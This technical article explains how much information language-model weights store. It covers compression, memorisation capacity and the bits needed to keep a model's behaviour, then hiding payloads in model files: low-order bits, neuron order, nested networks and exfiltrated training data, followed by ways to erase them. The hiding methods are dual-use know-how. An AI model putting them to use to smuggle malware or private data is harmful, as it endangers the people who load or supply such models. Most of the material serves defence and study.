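A weight in a BF16 language model takes up 16 bits, but a lossless compressor can store it in about 11. Four or five bits are usually enough to keep the model's behaviour nearly the same, and one small model kept most of its test score at just over one bit per weight after some retraining. Small language models have memorised about 3.6 bits of random data per weight. These figures differ because they measure four different quantities.

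### Four quantities

| Quantity | Definition | Bits per weight in a BF16 language model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored bits | File size divided by the number of weights | 16 |
| Entropy | Shortest average length of an exact code for the weights, coding them one at a time | 10.5 to 11.3 |
| Behaviour | Fewest bits from which one can rebuild a model with nearly the same outputs | 4 or 5 without retraining, fewer with it |
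| Capacity | Most training data that the weights can store and reproduce | 2 to 3.6 in the best-known measurements |

An untrained network shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a program fills a billion weights with random numbers from a bell curve and saves them in BF16. The file uses 16 bits per weight, and coding the weights one at a time can't reduce that below about 10.5. But anyone who has the program can recreate the network from the seed, the number that started the random generator, which may be only 64 bits long. The network has memorised nothing. Converting the file to FP32 doubles its size but doesn't change the other three quantities.

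### Predictable exponents, random mantissas

Entropy measures how unpredictable a value is. If value i occurs with probability p_i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

bits, and no exact code for independent values can be shorter on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result.

The exponent of a floating-point weight specifies which two powers of two the weight's magnitude lies between. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation σ is a power of two. Then 27 per cent of them lie between σ and 2σ in magnitude, 30 per cent between σ/2 and σ, 19 per cent in the next interval down and 10 per cent in the one after that. Four of the 256 possible exponents therefore cover 86 per cent of the weights. In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated that the exponent of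 such a weight has an entropy of 2.545 bits, although BF16 uses 8 bits to store it.

The mantissa gives the position inside the interval. Between σ/4 and σ/2 the bell curve is almost flat, so every position is about equally likely and the mantissa can hardly be compressed. The sign is about equally likely to be positive or negative. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) found that the BF16 models it measured fit this description well, with an entropy of 2.69 to 3.35 bits for the exponent, about 6.97 of 7 bits for the mantissa, and almost exactly 1 bit for the sign.

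DFloat11, a compressed format from Zhang, Sui and colleagues' *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), therefore leaves the sign and mantissa unchanged and applies Huffman coding to the exponents. With the bell curve above, the three most common exponents would get two-bit codes and the rare ones much longer codes. In the models they examined, only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents ever occurred. The format reduced Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes, or 10.9 bits per weight. Unlike rounding methods, it guarantees outputs identical to the last bit, because every weight is restored exactly before it is used.

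Later work has made this faster without making the files much smaller. *ZipServ* (2026) replaces the Huffman codes with fixed-length codes, which suit graphics processors better. It can do this because a short run of consecutive exponents covers 97.1 per cent of the weights on average. Zhu and colleagues compress the weights, activations and optimiser data during training, which cut the memory for a model with 162 million weights by 24.6 per cent but made each step 7.2 per cent slower. They also calculated that, for bell-curve weights, coding the entire number, including the mantissa, could save 0.081 bits more than coding only the exponent.

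Patterns between neighbouring weights don't help compression much either. When Bravo and colleagues treated two adjacent exponents as one symbol, the entropy fell by 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent. So about 10.5 bits per weight seems close to the limit for any compressor that uses only the statistics of the weights. One that used information about how training produced them could in principle do much better, as with the random seed.

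Formats with fewer bits have less waste to remove. E4M3, an 8-bit floating-point format, has only 4 exponent bits, so coding the exponent can save about 1.5 bits per weight at best. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) applies this coding to 8-bit models and suggests a floor of 4.67 bits per weight, with 2.67 for the exponent, one for the sign and one for the mantissa. That floor applies to floating-point numbers that keep a mantissa bit, and networks with 4-bit integer weights already run below it.

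For evenly spaced values with a small step s, the entropy of a bell-curve weight is approximately

H ≈ 2.05 + log₂(σ/s).

The earlier 4-bit example had a step of 0.43σ, which gives an entropy of 3.3 bits. At 8 bits the step was 0.024σ, which gives 7.4 bits. In FP32, where the mantissa has 16 more digits, the same weight has an entropy of about 26.5 bits. The entropy therefore depends mainly on how finely we record the weight. If we replaced the last few mantissa bits with random bits, the entropy would stay as high, even though those bits would no longer depend on the training data.

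### What one node can memorise

Researchers measure how much information a network's weights hold by training the network on random data. No general rule predicts random answers, so any accuracy above chance must come from information stored in the weights.

The oldest result concerns the perceptron, a single node that answers yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and no otherwise. Thomas Cover counted in 1965 how many different sets of answers it can give. With N weights and M examples in general position (roughly, with no accidental alignments among them), the number is

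2 × [C(M−1, 0) + C(M−1, 1) + … + C(M−1, N−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 weights and 4 examples this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, exactly half of the 16 possible sets of yes-or-no answers.

A perceptron with N weights can learn exactly half of the possible sets of yes-or-no answers to M random examples when M = 2N. In large networks, this share falls abruptly as M passes 2N. A perceptron with 100 weights can learn almost any set of answers to 150 examples, but fewer than one set in a thousand for 250 examples. Each random answer is one bit, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight. Elizabeth Gardner derived the same limit in 1988 with methods from statistical physics.

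Cover's weights can be any real numbers, so their precision is unlimited. When the weights can only be +1 or −1, as in Baldassi and colleagues' node, the limit is about 0.83 examples per weight. So going from one bit of precision to infinitely many raises a perceptron's capacity by a factor of only 2.4.

Networks with more structure can exceed 2 bits. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo trained recurrent networks to give random yes-or-no answers to random inputs. These networks apply the same weights repeatedly over several time steps. The researchers found a capacity of about 5 bits per weight, varying between 3 and 6 across six designs and a wide range of sizes. More time steps raised the figure, with diminishing gains. At each network size, the researchers ran more than a thousand searches over the training settings and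 kept the best result, so they probably came closer to the true limit than most studies do.

### What a language model can memorise

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store, instead of how many random answers. They trained language models on controlled datasets in which each fact has three parts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), so they could count the information in the data. The models stored a maximum of 2 bits of knowledge per weight in a form they could use to answer questions. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

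The year an institution was founded holds log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits of information if it could be any of about 500 years, so 14 billion bits would be enough to store about 1.5 billion such dates.

The capacity stayed at 2 bits per weight when Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights to 8-bit integers. Facts can therefore make up a quarter of the stored bits in an 8-bit model, compared with an eighth at 16 bits. The half of the file that rounding removed wasn't needed to store the facts.

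Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, went back to random data. They generated strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 options, so each token had 11 bits of information and each string had 704. A model that has learnt nothing gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2,048. If training raises this to 1/2, an ideal compressor working with the model needs 1 bit for the token instead of 11, and the other 10 must be in the weights. The total is

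memorised bits = Σ (log₂ V + log₂ p),

where V is the number of options, p is the probability that the model gives to the correct one, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the training data.

They trained models similar to GPT-2, with about 100,000 to 20 million weights, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorised small sets completely. Beyond a certain set size, the total amount memorised stopped rising, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 strings. Across the models, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight.

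This training used BF16. When Morris and colleagues repeated it in FP32 with 16 combinations of depth and width, the average capacity rose from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, a gain of 0.32 bits for 16 more bits of storage. Even this small gain may not come from the extra storage itself, because BF16 training can lose small updates, which may make the model memorise less well.

Real training data far exceeds this capacity. At 3.6 bits per weight, the team's example model, which has 8 billion weights, could memorise 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training data. This model has to learn general patterns instead, and in the team's experiments with ordinary text, models began to do so once the data exceeded their capacity. Such a model can still memorise some passages exactly, particularly those that appear many times.

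### Why the capacity figures differ

Song and Ye used the same method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) and found only 0.785 bits per weight (95 per cent interval 0.766 to 0.825). They needed the figure to study why some small models memorise arithmetic problems long before they learn the rule. The training settings that suited that question also made memorising harder.

Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 weights. Each example paired four random input tokens with an answer chosen at random from 115 options, which carries 6.8 bits of information. At each training step, dropout set a random fifth of the values inside certain layers to zero, which stops a network from relying on any exact combination of values. Weight decay also shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent at each update, so a weight would halve in about 700 updates unless the data kept pushing it away from zero.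 Both techniques are meant to discourage memorisation.

Song and Ye also trained for fewer passes through the data, stopping after 5,000, or earlier if the loss had stopped improving. At Morris and colleagues' settings, training the model with 6.86 million weights on a dataset just large enough to fill it would take more than 50,000 passes. Low precision can't explain the difference, because Song and Ye used 32-bit weights.

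| Study | Network | What it memorised | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover; Gardner | Perceptron, real-valued weights | Random yes-or-no answers | 2 |
| Baldassi and colleagues | Perceptron, binary weights | Random yes-or-no answers | 0.83 |
| Collins and colleagues | Recurrent networks | Random yes-or-no answers | About 5 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Language models | Facts | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Small GPT-2-style models | Random strings of tokens | 3.5 (BF16), 3.8 (FP32) |
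| Song and Ye | Very small language models | Random answers out of 115 | 0.785 |

The two perceptron limits are theoretical, while the other figures are measurements from particular training runs. Gradient descent may miss better settings of the weights, so Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound. N weights with P bits each have only 2^(P×N) possible settings, so P bits per weight is a strict upper bound. For BF16 models, the gap between 3.6 and 16 bits per weight is wide, but the FP32 result suggests that training wouldn't close much of it.

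The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits probably depends on what counts as memory. Morris and colleagues count any increase in a token's probability, even if the model still wouldn't produce that token. Facts are only useful if the model can retrieve them from a question, and the model also has to use some of its weights for the sentences that contain them. So 2 bits may be the better guide to how much knowledge a weight can hold, and 3.6 to how much raw data it can hold.

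All the models in these experiments had learnt artificial data, so full-sized models may not have similar limits. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights on 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts. Across 93 of them, the logarithm of the number of weights explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores. Small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests, but newer models did no better on Li's questions than older ones of the same size, as we would expect if facts take up a fixed amount of space. However, Li didn't measure how many bits that is, and a model's score predicts its size only to within a factor of about three.

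If facts take up space that skills don't, low precision should damage them first, as it did in the 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B-Base.

### How few bits can carry a model's behaviour

The number of bits needed to preserve a model's behaviour depends on how closely the compressed model has to match the original. In the earlier tests, about 5 bits per weight were enough to keep benchmark scores, but keeping nearly all the individual answers took about 8. Any such figure is an upper limit, because a better method might need fewer bits, and no general procedure can find the shortest possible description of a model.

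Retraining lowers the limit considerably. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed Qwen2-1.5B with a method similar to AQLM, the codebook method described earlier. They then expanded it back into ordinary weights and retrained these on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data. Unlike in quantisation-aware training, the weights didn't have to return to the codebook afterwards. They did the same with Qwen2-7B but retrained it on only 50 million tokens.

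| Model | Bits per weight before retraining | MMLU | Loss on web text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original, not retrained) | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| | Random weights | 25.6 | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original, not retrained) | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 3.22 |
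| | Random weights | 27.4 | 6.0 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. Random weights that went through the same retraining stayed at chance, so the new text alone could not have taught the model what MMLU tests. Most of that knowledge must have survived in the 1.15 bits, even though the compressed weights were a poor copy of the originals. For independent bell-curve values, the typical error at 1.15 bits is at least 45 per cent of σ, almost four times the error of 4-bit rounding.

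Rebuilding the model requires the retraining text as well as the compressed weights, so the figure of 1.15 bits per weight doesn't describe the model as a whole. At the original model's loss, a billion tokens of web text carry about 4.7 billion bits, more than twice as many as the compressed weights. A model starting from random weights couldn't reach a good MMLU score by training on that text, but a damaged copy of a trained model may be able to learn much more from it.

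The loss on web text also shows damage that didn't appear in the MMLU score. It rose by 0.41 nats, which makes the perplexity 1.5 times as high. If the original model had memorised 3.6 bits per weight, 1.15 bits per weight couldn't have held all of that information, and what was lost could well be rare details that no exam question covers.

Qwen2-7B did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits and 5 points even at 3.01 bits, where AQLM scored about the same. This may be because it was retrained less, but nobody has shown that it would recover with more retraining.

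Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B could be compressed to 0.1 bits per weight, which would shrink it 160-fold. They base this on the compressed weights' mean squared error, not on full tests of the model. A low error is weak evidence because larger models tend to have smaller weights, which lowers the mean squared error even if the compression captures nothing. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, replacing them all with zero gives an error of only 0.0004. If the weights were independent and followed a bell curve, 0.1 bits per weight could capture at most 13 per cent of their variance. The weights would need a great deal of shared structure for the claim to be true, and there was little sign of it in the lossless compression results.

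### The slack in a model with 7 billion weights

A BF16 model with 7 billion weights has 112 billion stored bits, or 14 gigabytes. If 4 bits per weight are enough to keep its behaviour, it needs 28 billion bits, or 3.5 gigabytes. The difference is

7 billion × (16 − 4) = 84 billion bits,

or 10.5 gigabytes, which is three quarters of the file.

Not all of this is slack, meaning bits that can change without noticeably changing the outputs. We can use entropy to divide up the 16 bits if we assume that the weights follow a bell curve and that the 4-bit step is 0.43σ, as before.

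| Part of each weight | Bits | In 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, mostly in the exponent | 5.5 | 4.8 GB |
| Unpredictable, but lost in 4-bit rounding | 7.2 | 6.3 GB |
| Unpredictable, and kept by 4-bit rounding | 3.3 | 2.9 GB |

The 4.8 gigabytes of predictable bits can store other data only if the file is re-encoded. In an ordinary BF16 file, flipping an exponent bit changes the weight by at least a factor of two. That leaves about 6.3 gigabytes that could change in place while the file kept its usual statistics, which is also roughly the largest payload it could hold under these assumptions.

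Overwriting those bits would do somewhat more harm than rounding. Rounding moves a weight to the middle of its interval, while overwriting can move it anywhere in the interval, which doubles the mean squared error. Under the curvature formula, the intervals would have to be narrower by a factor of √2 to keep the damage the same. That would reduce the capacity by half a bit per weight, to a total of about 5.9 gigabytes.

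The largest uncertainty is whether 4 bits are enough. If the model's outputs must stay as close to the original as 8-bit rounding keeps them, the first calculation gives 7 gigabytes instead of 10.5. If the owner is willing to retrain the model and 1.15 bits are enough, as they nearly were for Qwen2-1.5B on one test, the calculation gives 13 gigabytes. It also treats every weight alike, but a change that would be harmless in most weights could ruin the model if made to a super weight. And the best 4-bit methods are designed so that their rounding errors partly cancel, but the errors from arbitrary new bits wouldn't.

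## How much data can be hidden in the weights, and can it be removed?

A BF16 language model with 7 billion weights has room for several gigabytes of hidden data in its low-order bits, and for less than a megabyte in the order of its neurons. Rounding the model to 4 bits reduces the room in unused bits to tens of megabytes. Anyone who receives the model can easily erase data hidden in the low-order bits or the neuron order, even without knowing whether any is there. Data that the network has been trained to reproduce is much harder to remove, because it is part of the network's learnt behaviour.

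### Data outside and inside the computation

If changing some bits of the weights doesn't noticeably change the network's outputs, nobody can tell from the outputs what those bits contain. Extracting them takes a separate program that opens the file and reads the right positions. Any data that somebody can recover by giving the network inputs and recording its answers must therefore be in bits that affect the answers.

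A payload (data unrelated to the model's task) does nothing by itself in unused bits. Malicious software stored there can't run unless another program reads and starts it. Wood and Stringer report that real attacks through published models have usually kept the malicious code outside the weights. Unused bits are also easy to wipe because the network doesn't need them.

### Overwriting the low-order bits

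*Steganographic* methods hide the fact that a message exists. *EvilModel* (2021) showed that they work on neural networks by hiding 36.9 megabytes of malware in AlexNet, an early image classifier that takes up 178 megabytes. The malware completely replaced weights that mattered little. The network lost about 1 per cent of its accuracy, and antivirus programs didn't flag the file.

In *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler method, overwriting the last few bits of every weight. They trained three networks to sort 15,356 malicious programs into ten families, using only how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred in a program. They then replaced the last n bits of each 32-bit weight with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and measured the accuracy for every n.

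| Network | Weights | Accuracy before | Bits overwritten per weight | Capacity as published | Corrected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a stack of ordinary layers) | 34,148 | 84% | 21 | 700 KB | 90 KB |
| Convolutional network (a design mainly for images) | 1.6 million | 74% | 22 | 34.1 MB | 4.5 MB |
| Transformer (the design behind language models) | 176 million | 100% | 24 | 3.92 GB | 527 MB |

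The published capacities are about eight times too large because they are bit counts labelled as bytes. The whole Transformer is only 703 megabytes, so it can't hold 3.92 gigabytes of hidden data.

The 24 bits are still remarkable because overwriting that many bits of an FP32 weight replaces all 23 mantissa bits and the lowest exponent bit. The sign remains, but the other seven exponent bits fix the magnitude only to within a factor of about four. The weight 0.31, for example, could become anything between 0.125 and 0.5. Random data typically changes a weight by about half its size, four times the error of 4-bit rounding. Under the curvature formula, that should do about 17 times as much damage.

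A language model probably wouldn't tolerate this. The Transformer had an easy task and more than 11,000 weights for every program in the data. Its perfect score is also surprising, since the other two networks scored 74 and 84 per cent on the same data. One possible reason for the perfect score is that some test programs closely resembled training programs.

*On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) extended the experiment to ten models and allowed accuracy to fall by only about 1 per cent. The models tolerated between 19 and 27 overwritten bits. Under this stricter limit, the multilayer perceptron dropped from 21 bits to 19, which gives it a capacity of 81 kilobytes.

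One of the ten was InceptionV3, an image classifier whose final layers the team had retrained to recognise malware. The retrained weights tolerated 25 overwritten bits each, but the weights kept from the original training on photographs tolerated only 14. There were ten times as many of the original weights, so they still provided 38 of the network's 45 megabytes of space for hidden data.

Tests on a harder task give a better idea of what ordinary networks tolerate. In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) tested nine image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They were looking for ways to save energy, so they set the low-order bits of the weights to zero instead of storing data in them. For an accuracy loss of about 1 per cent, AlexNet, the least accurate network, tolerated 24 zeroed bits per weight, and the others tolerated 18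 to 20. InceptionV3 tolerated 20, six more than its original weights had tolerated in the malware test. Nobody has explained the difference, so a figure from one task can't safely be applied to another.

All these networks used 32-bit weights, and BF16 leaves out the lowest 16 bits. A network that tolerates 18 overwritten bits per weight in FP32 therefore has about two spare bits per weight in BF16.

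Language models may have more room for hidden data. Replacing six of the seven mantissa bits in a BF16 weight with random data causes a typical error of 13 per cent of the weight's size, about the same as the 12 per cent from 4-bit rounding. At six bits per weight, 7 billion weights could hold 5.25 gigabytes. This is close to the 5.9 gigabytes estimated earlier from the entropy of the weights, although both estimates assume that the model tolerates errors of this size.

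### Data in the order of the neurons

It is also possible to store data without changing the value of any weight, by reordering the nodes of a layer, also called neurons. As in the earlier shuffling test, a matching change in the next layer keeps the network's function the same. A layer with n interchangeable neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, so the choice of order can carry

log₂(n!) bits.

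Four neurons have 24 possible orders, which can encode 4.6 bits, enough for a 4-bit message. The sender and reader need to agree in advance on a standard order to compare with.

Wood and Stringer calculated the capacity of several language models. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 14,336 interchangeable neurons each. The order of the neurons in each layer can encode 177,267 bits, or about 12.4 bits per neuron. Another 4,096 channels run through the whole network, and reordering them consistently in every layer adds 43,250 bits. The total is 5,715,794 bits, or 714 kilobytes.

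| Model | Capacity of the neuron order |
|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) | 173 KB |
| Mistral 7B | 714 KB |
| CodeLlama 34B | 1.7 MB |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.8 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.0 MB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.7 MB |

The GPT-OSS models can hold more hidden data than you would expect from their size because they are mixture-of-experts models. Each expert has its own neurons to reorder, and the smaller of the two models has 768 experts.

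To check the calculation, they filled Mistral 7B to capacity with an animated picture and recovered it perfectly. The model's most likely next token changed at 1.3 per cent of positions, the same rate as after a random shuffle.

This is very little data compared with what the low-order bits can hold. In a model with 7 billion weights, the lowest bit of each weight gives 875 megabytes in total, over 1,200 times as much as the neuron order of Mistral 7B can hold. Reordering has the advantage of leaving the network's function unchanged, apart from numerical noise. Earlier researchers hid malware samples in networks that ranged from a few kilobytes to megabytes, and the smaller samples would fit in the neuron order.

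### Training data that leaves with the model

Whoever hides the data doesn't need to have it beforehand. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a company that trains a model on private data with somebody else's code. The company runs the code on an isolated computer, so the code can't send anything out. But when the company later publishes the model or lets outsiders use it, the model can carry the private data out.

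They tested three ways of storing the data for someone who can later read the weights. The simplest puts it in the low-order bits. The other two add a term to the training loss that either makes the weights correlate with the private data or makes each weight's sign encode one bit. The company could mistake the extra term for ordinary weight decay.

The signs of the weights affect the network's outputs, but the network can still learn its task because it is over-parameterised. Many settings of its weights work well, and some of them also have the signs needed to encode the hidden data. In one experiment, a text classifier's weights stored 70 per cent of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy.

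A fourth method works even if the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. The training code adds artificial examples whose labels encode the private data, and the network memorises them while it learns its real task. The attacker later submits the same artificial inputs and reads the data from the answers. If the network has only two possible answers, each query reveals one bit, so a grey picture of 50 by 50 pixels with 16 shades would take 10,000 queries. Song and colleagues recovered 17 complete photographs of faces from a network that only classified people by gender.

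The artificial labels are unrelated to the inputs, so learning them means memorising random data. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, 7 billion weights could memorise about 3.2 gigabytes, but the network would then have no capacity left for its real task.

### One network inside another

An attacker can also hide an entire network inside another. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) gives the example of an industrial spy who smuggles a secret model out of a company inside a harmless one. The harmless model works normally, but the spy's partner can use a secret key to reorder its weights, which turns it into a network for another task.

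This reordering moves individual weights to unrelated places in a layer, so it changes the network's function completely, unlike a reordering of neurons. Each training step adds the losses of both networks, and gradient descent on the sum moves the weights toward values that work well in both orders.

Guo and colleagues tested this on ResNet50 with four image tasks. The table compares networks trained on one task each with a single network trained on all four that uses its weights in a different order for each task.

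| Task | One task | Four tasks in the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 categories) | 93.4% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) | 68.2% | 65.8% |
| House numbers | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Traffic signs | 97.8% | 97.1% |

With only two tasks, no network lost more than one point. Another version lost at most 0.6 points with all four tasks, but its normalisation needed a separate set of constants for every hidden network, and an inspector could notice the extra sets in the file.

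Here every weight is used by two or more networks, so the hidden network doesn't depend on low-order bits. Rounding would give the weights the same errors in either order, so the hidden network should tolerate it about as well as the visible one.

An inspector who suspects a particular secret task could search for the hidden network by checking whether any ordering of the weights gives a network that performs well on that task. Guo and colleagues also proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

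Even finding such an order wouldn't prove that somebody had hidden a network. The team took a network trained only on CIFAR-100, with nothing hidden in it, and rearranged its weights to match those of a CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible. The rearranged network classified 90.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

If someone can choose any rearrangement of a network's weights, the rearrangement itself can supply the information for a different model. A single layer of ResNet50 with 36,864 weights has about 10^152,336 possible orders, so specifying one takes 13.7 bits per weight, far more than most networks need to work. A secret key of a few hundred bits is much too short to describe a network, so if a key that short turns the weights into a working model for another task, somebody must have trained them to do so. An inspector would struggle to find the hidden model because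 a good key is practically impossible to guess.

### Watermarks

The same techniques can be used legitimately to watermark a model with hidden information that identifies its owner or which copy someone leaked. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model's owner could hide a second network in it and use the key as proof of ownership.

A watermark needs little data, since 20 bits are enough to tell a million copies apart. The owner can therefore spread each bit over a huge number of weights, which makes the watermark hard to destroy.

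Suppose the owner of a model marks it by moving each of its 350 million weights up or down by 0.001σ in a secret pattern, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. To check for the mark, the owner multiplies each weight by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and adds up the results. The small changes all add in the same direction, giving 350,000,000 × 0.001σ = 350,000σ. The original weights are unrelated to the pattern, so they mostly cancel, leaving noise of only about √350,000,000 × σ, or 19,000σ. The mark is about 18 times as large as this noise.

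Rounding to 4 bits hardly affects a hidden bit that is spread across many weights, even though the rounding step of 0.43σ is 430 times as large as the change to each weight. The change pushes about one weight in 430 over a rounding boundary to the next allowed value, and these larger moves add up to about the same total as the original changes. The rounding errors raise the noise by less than 1 per cent. A model with 7 billion weights has room for 20 such bits.

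According to *Find the Lady* (2023), designers of weight watermarks usually make them withstand fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation but assume that the marked weights stay in place. Reordering the neurons moves those weights. An owner who kept the original model may be able to restore the order by matching each neuron with the most similar one in the original, but a program that reads a payload on a stranger's computer usually has no original to compare with.

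### Why a scan may find nothing

Well-encrypted data looks random, and so do most mantissa bits of ordinary weights, which is why those bits hardly compress. Scanning the file for suspicious patterns therefore gives much the same result whether the bits come from training or from an encrypted payload.

The highest mantissa bit isn't quite random. If the weights follow a bell curve, 68 per cent of those between σ and 2σ are in the lower half of that interval, which makes their highest mantissa bit 0. Overwriting that bit with random data would lower the share to 50 per cent, an obvious change across billions of weights. Overwriting an exponent bit, as in the 24-bit experiment, would be even easier to detect because exponents are very predictable. But the lowest bits of an FP32 weight are already almost exactly random, so a payload there leaves hardly any statistical trace.

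It is also hard to tell whether the order of the neurons hides a message, because training isn't known to favour any particular order. Wood and Stringer found one weakness in this method, which is that a 4-bit message in the order of four neurons uses only 16 of the 24 possible orders. Someone who knows the standard order could accept only models that use one of the other eight orders, which can't contain a message. This test fails if the standard order depends on a secret key.

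Comparing a downloaded file with the publisher's original reveals any change immediately. If no trustworthy original is available, one recommendation is to remove possible payloads from every model instead of trying to detect them.

### Removing data without finding it

The table shows how four treatments affect data stored in different ways. Several entries are inferred from how the methods work, not from direct tests.

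| Treatment | Low-order bits | Signs | Order of the neurons | Data the network can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | Erased | Mostly kept | Unreadable with the published method | Mostly kept |
| Overwriting low-order bits | Erased | Kept | Probably unreadable | Mostly kept |
| Fine-tuning | Damaged, unless stored with redundancy | Mostly kept | Probably unreadable | Uncertain |
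| Reordering the neurons | Scrambled | Scrambled | Erased | Kept |

Rounding removes every bit finer than the rounding step. It keeps each weight's sign unless the weight becomes zero. For weights that follow a bell curve, that happens to about 1 per cent at 8 bits and 17 per cent at 4 bits, so a payload stored in the signs could survive if it has enough redundancy. The published method for reading the neuron order fails after rounding because it works out the standard order from the exact weights, which rounding changes.

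Overwriting the low-order bits works because the model tolerates a defender's changes to them just as it tolerates an attacker's. Agrawal and colleagues compare this to a censor who randomises the low-order bits of every picture, whether or not it contains a message. If those bits already hold an encrypted payload, overwriting them does no further damage on average, because encrypted data is already effectively random. For a clean model, rounding is better because it removes the same bits with less damage, although it can also activate behaviour that somebody planted in advance.

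Fine-tuning is a less reliable way to remove hidden data. Many of its updates are too small to change a weight stored in BF16, so part of a payload may stay intact. A few wrong bits can still ruin a program stored without error correction. But MaleficNet, a method by Hitaj and colleagues, spreads each bit over many weights and adds error correction so that the payload survives fine-tuning and pruning.

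### How well reordering works

Most hiding methods rely on the data staying in fixed positions, and reordering the neurons moves it. NeuPerm (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) reordered neurons within individual parts of a language model, which moved about 60 per cent of the weights. Wood and Stringer also reorder the channels that run through the whole network, which moves all the weights.

They tested both methods on TinyLlama, placing payloads in one matrix at a time. Their own method made the payload unrecoverable in every trial. The table shows how often NeuPerm did so.

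| Location of the payload | MaleficNet | Low-order bits, small payload | Low-order bits, large payload | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention | 77% | 77% | 98% | 98% |

The embedding results are zero because NeuPerm doesn't move any weights there. In the attention layers, it shuffles a few large blocks of weights. TinyLlama has four such blocks per layer, which can be arranged in 24 orders. A small payload in the first block survives if that block stays in place, which happens in 6 of the 24 orders (25 per cent). A payload spread over all four blocks survives only if none of them moves, which happens in 1 of the 24 (about 4 per cent).

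The designers of the competing method made this comparison, but these simple counts explain NeuPerm's failures and agree well with the measurements. Larger models don't solve the problem. Llama 3.3 70B has eight blocks per layer, so a small payload in the first block would still survive one time in eight.

Wood and Stringer avoid such failures by using only orders in which nothing stays in its original place. About 63 per cent of random orders leave at least one item where it was, so their program discards those and draws again. To remove a message stored in the order of the neurons, the program has to shuffle the neurons inside each layer as well as the channels, because shuffling the channels moves every weight but can leave the neuron order unchanged.

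The treatment has very little effect on the model's output. After it removed the animated picture from Mistral 7B, the most likely next token differed from the original model's at 1.25 per cent of positions, no more than the usual numerical noise. The treatment requires software written for each model design and a safe way to load the weights without running any code that comes with them.

Reordering can't remove data that the network reproduces in its answers, because it doesn't change the function the network computes. The gender classifier would still reproduce the faces. To remove them, the defender would have to change how the network responds to the artificial inputs without knowing what those inputs are. Checking the training code beforehand is safer, but Song and colleagues point out that many users can't, because they lack the expertise or the code is secret.

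### The room left at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues recommend storing weights in fewer bits to leave less room for hidden data. In a model that already has 4-bit integer weights, even the lowest bit matters. Filling it with random data moves half the weights by a whole step, s. This adds a mean squared error of s²/2 to the s²/12 from rounding, making the total error seven times as large as the rounding error alone. Rounding the model to 3 bits instead would make the error only 5.4 times as large.

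A smaller payload can still fit. If only one weight in a hundred carries a hidden bit, the damage rises by 6 per cent, and a model with 7 billion weights can hold 8.75 megabytes. The scales may also have spare precision. With one FP16 scale for every 128 weights, the model has 55 million scales. Overwriting the last five mantissa bits of each would make room for 34 megabytes, change each scale by at most about 3 per cent, and increase the rounding damage by less than 1 per cent. NVFP4's block scales have much less room for hidden data because they have only three mantissa bits.

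These estimates add up to about 43 megabytes, less than a hundredth of what the BF16 version could hold but more than the malware in *EvilModel*.

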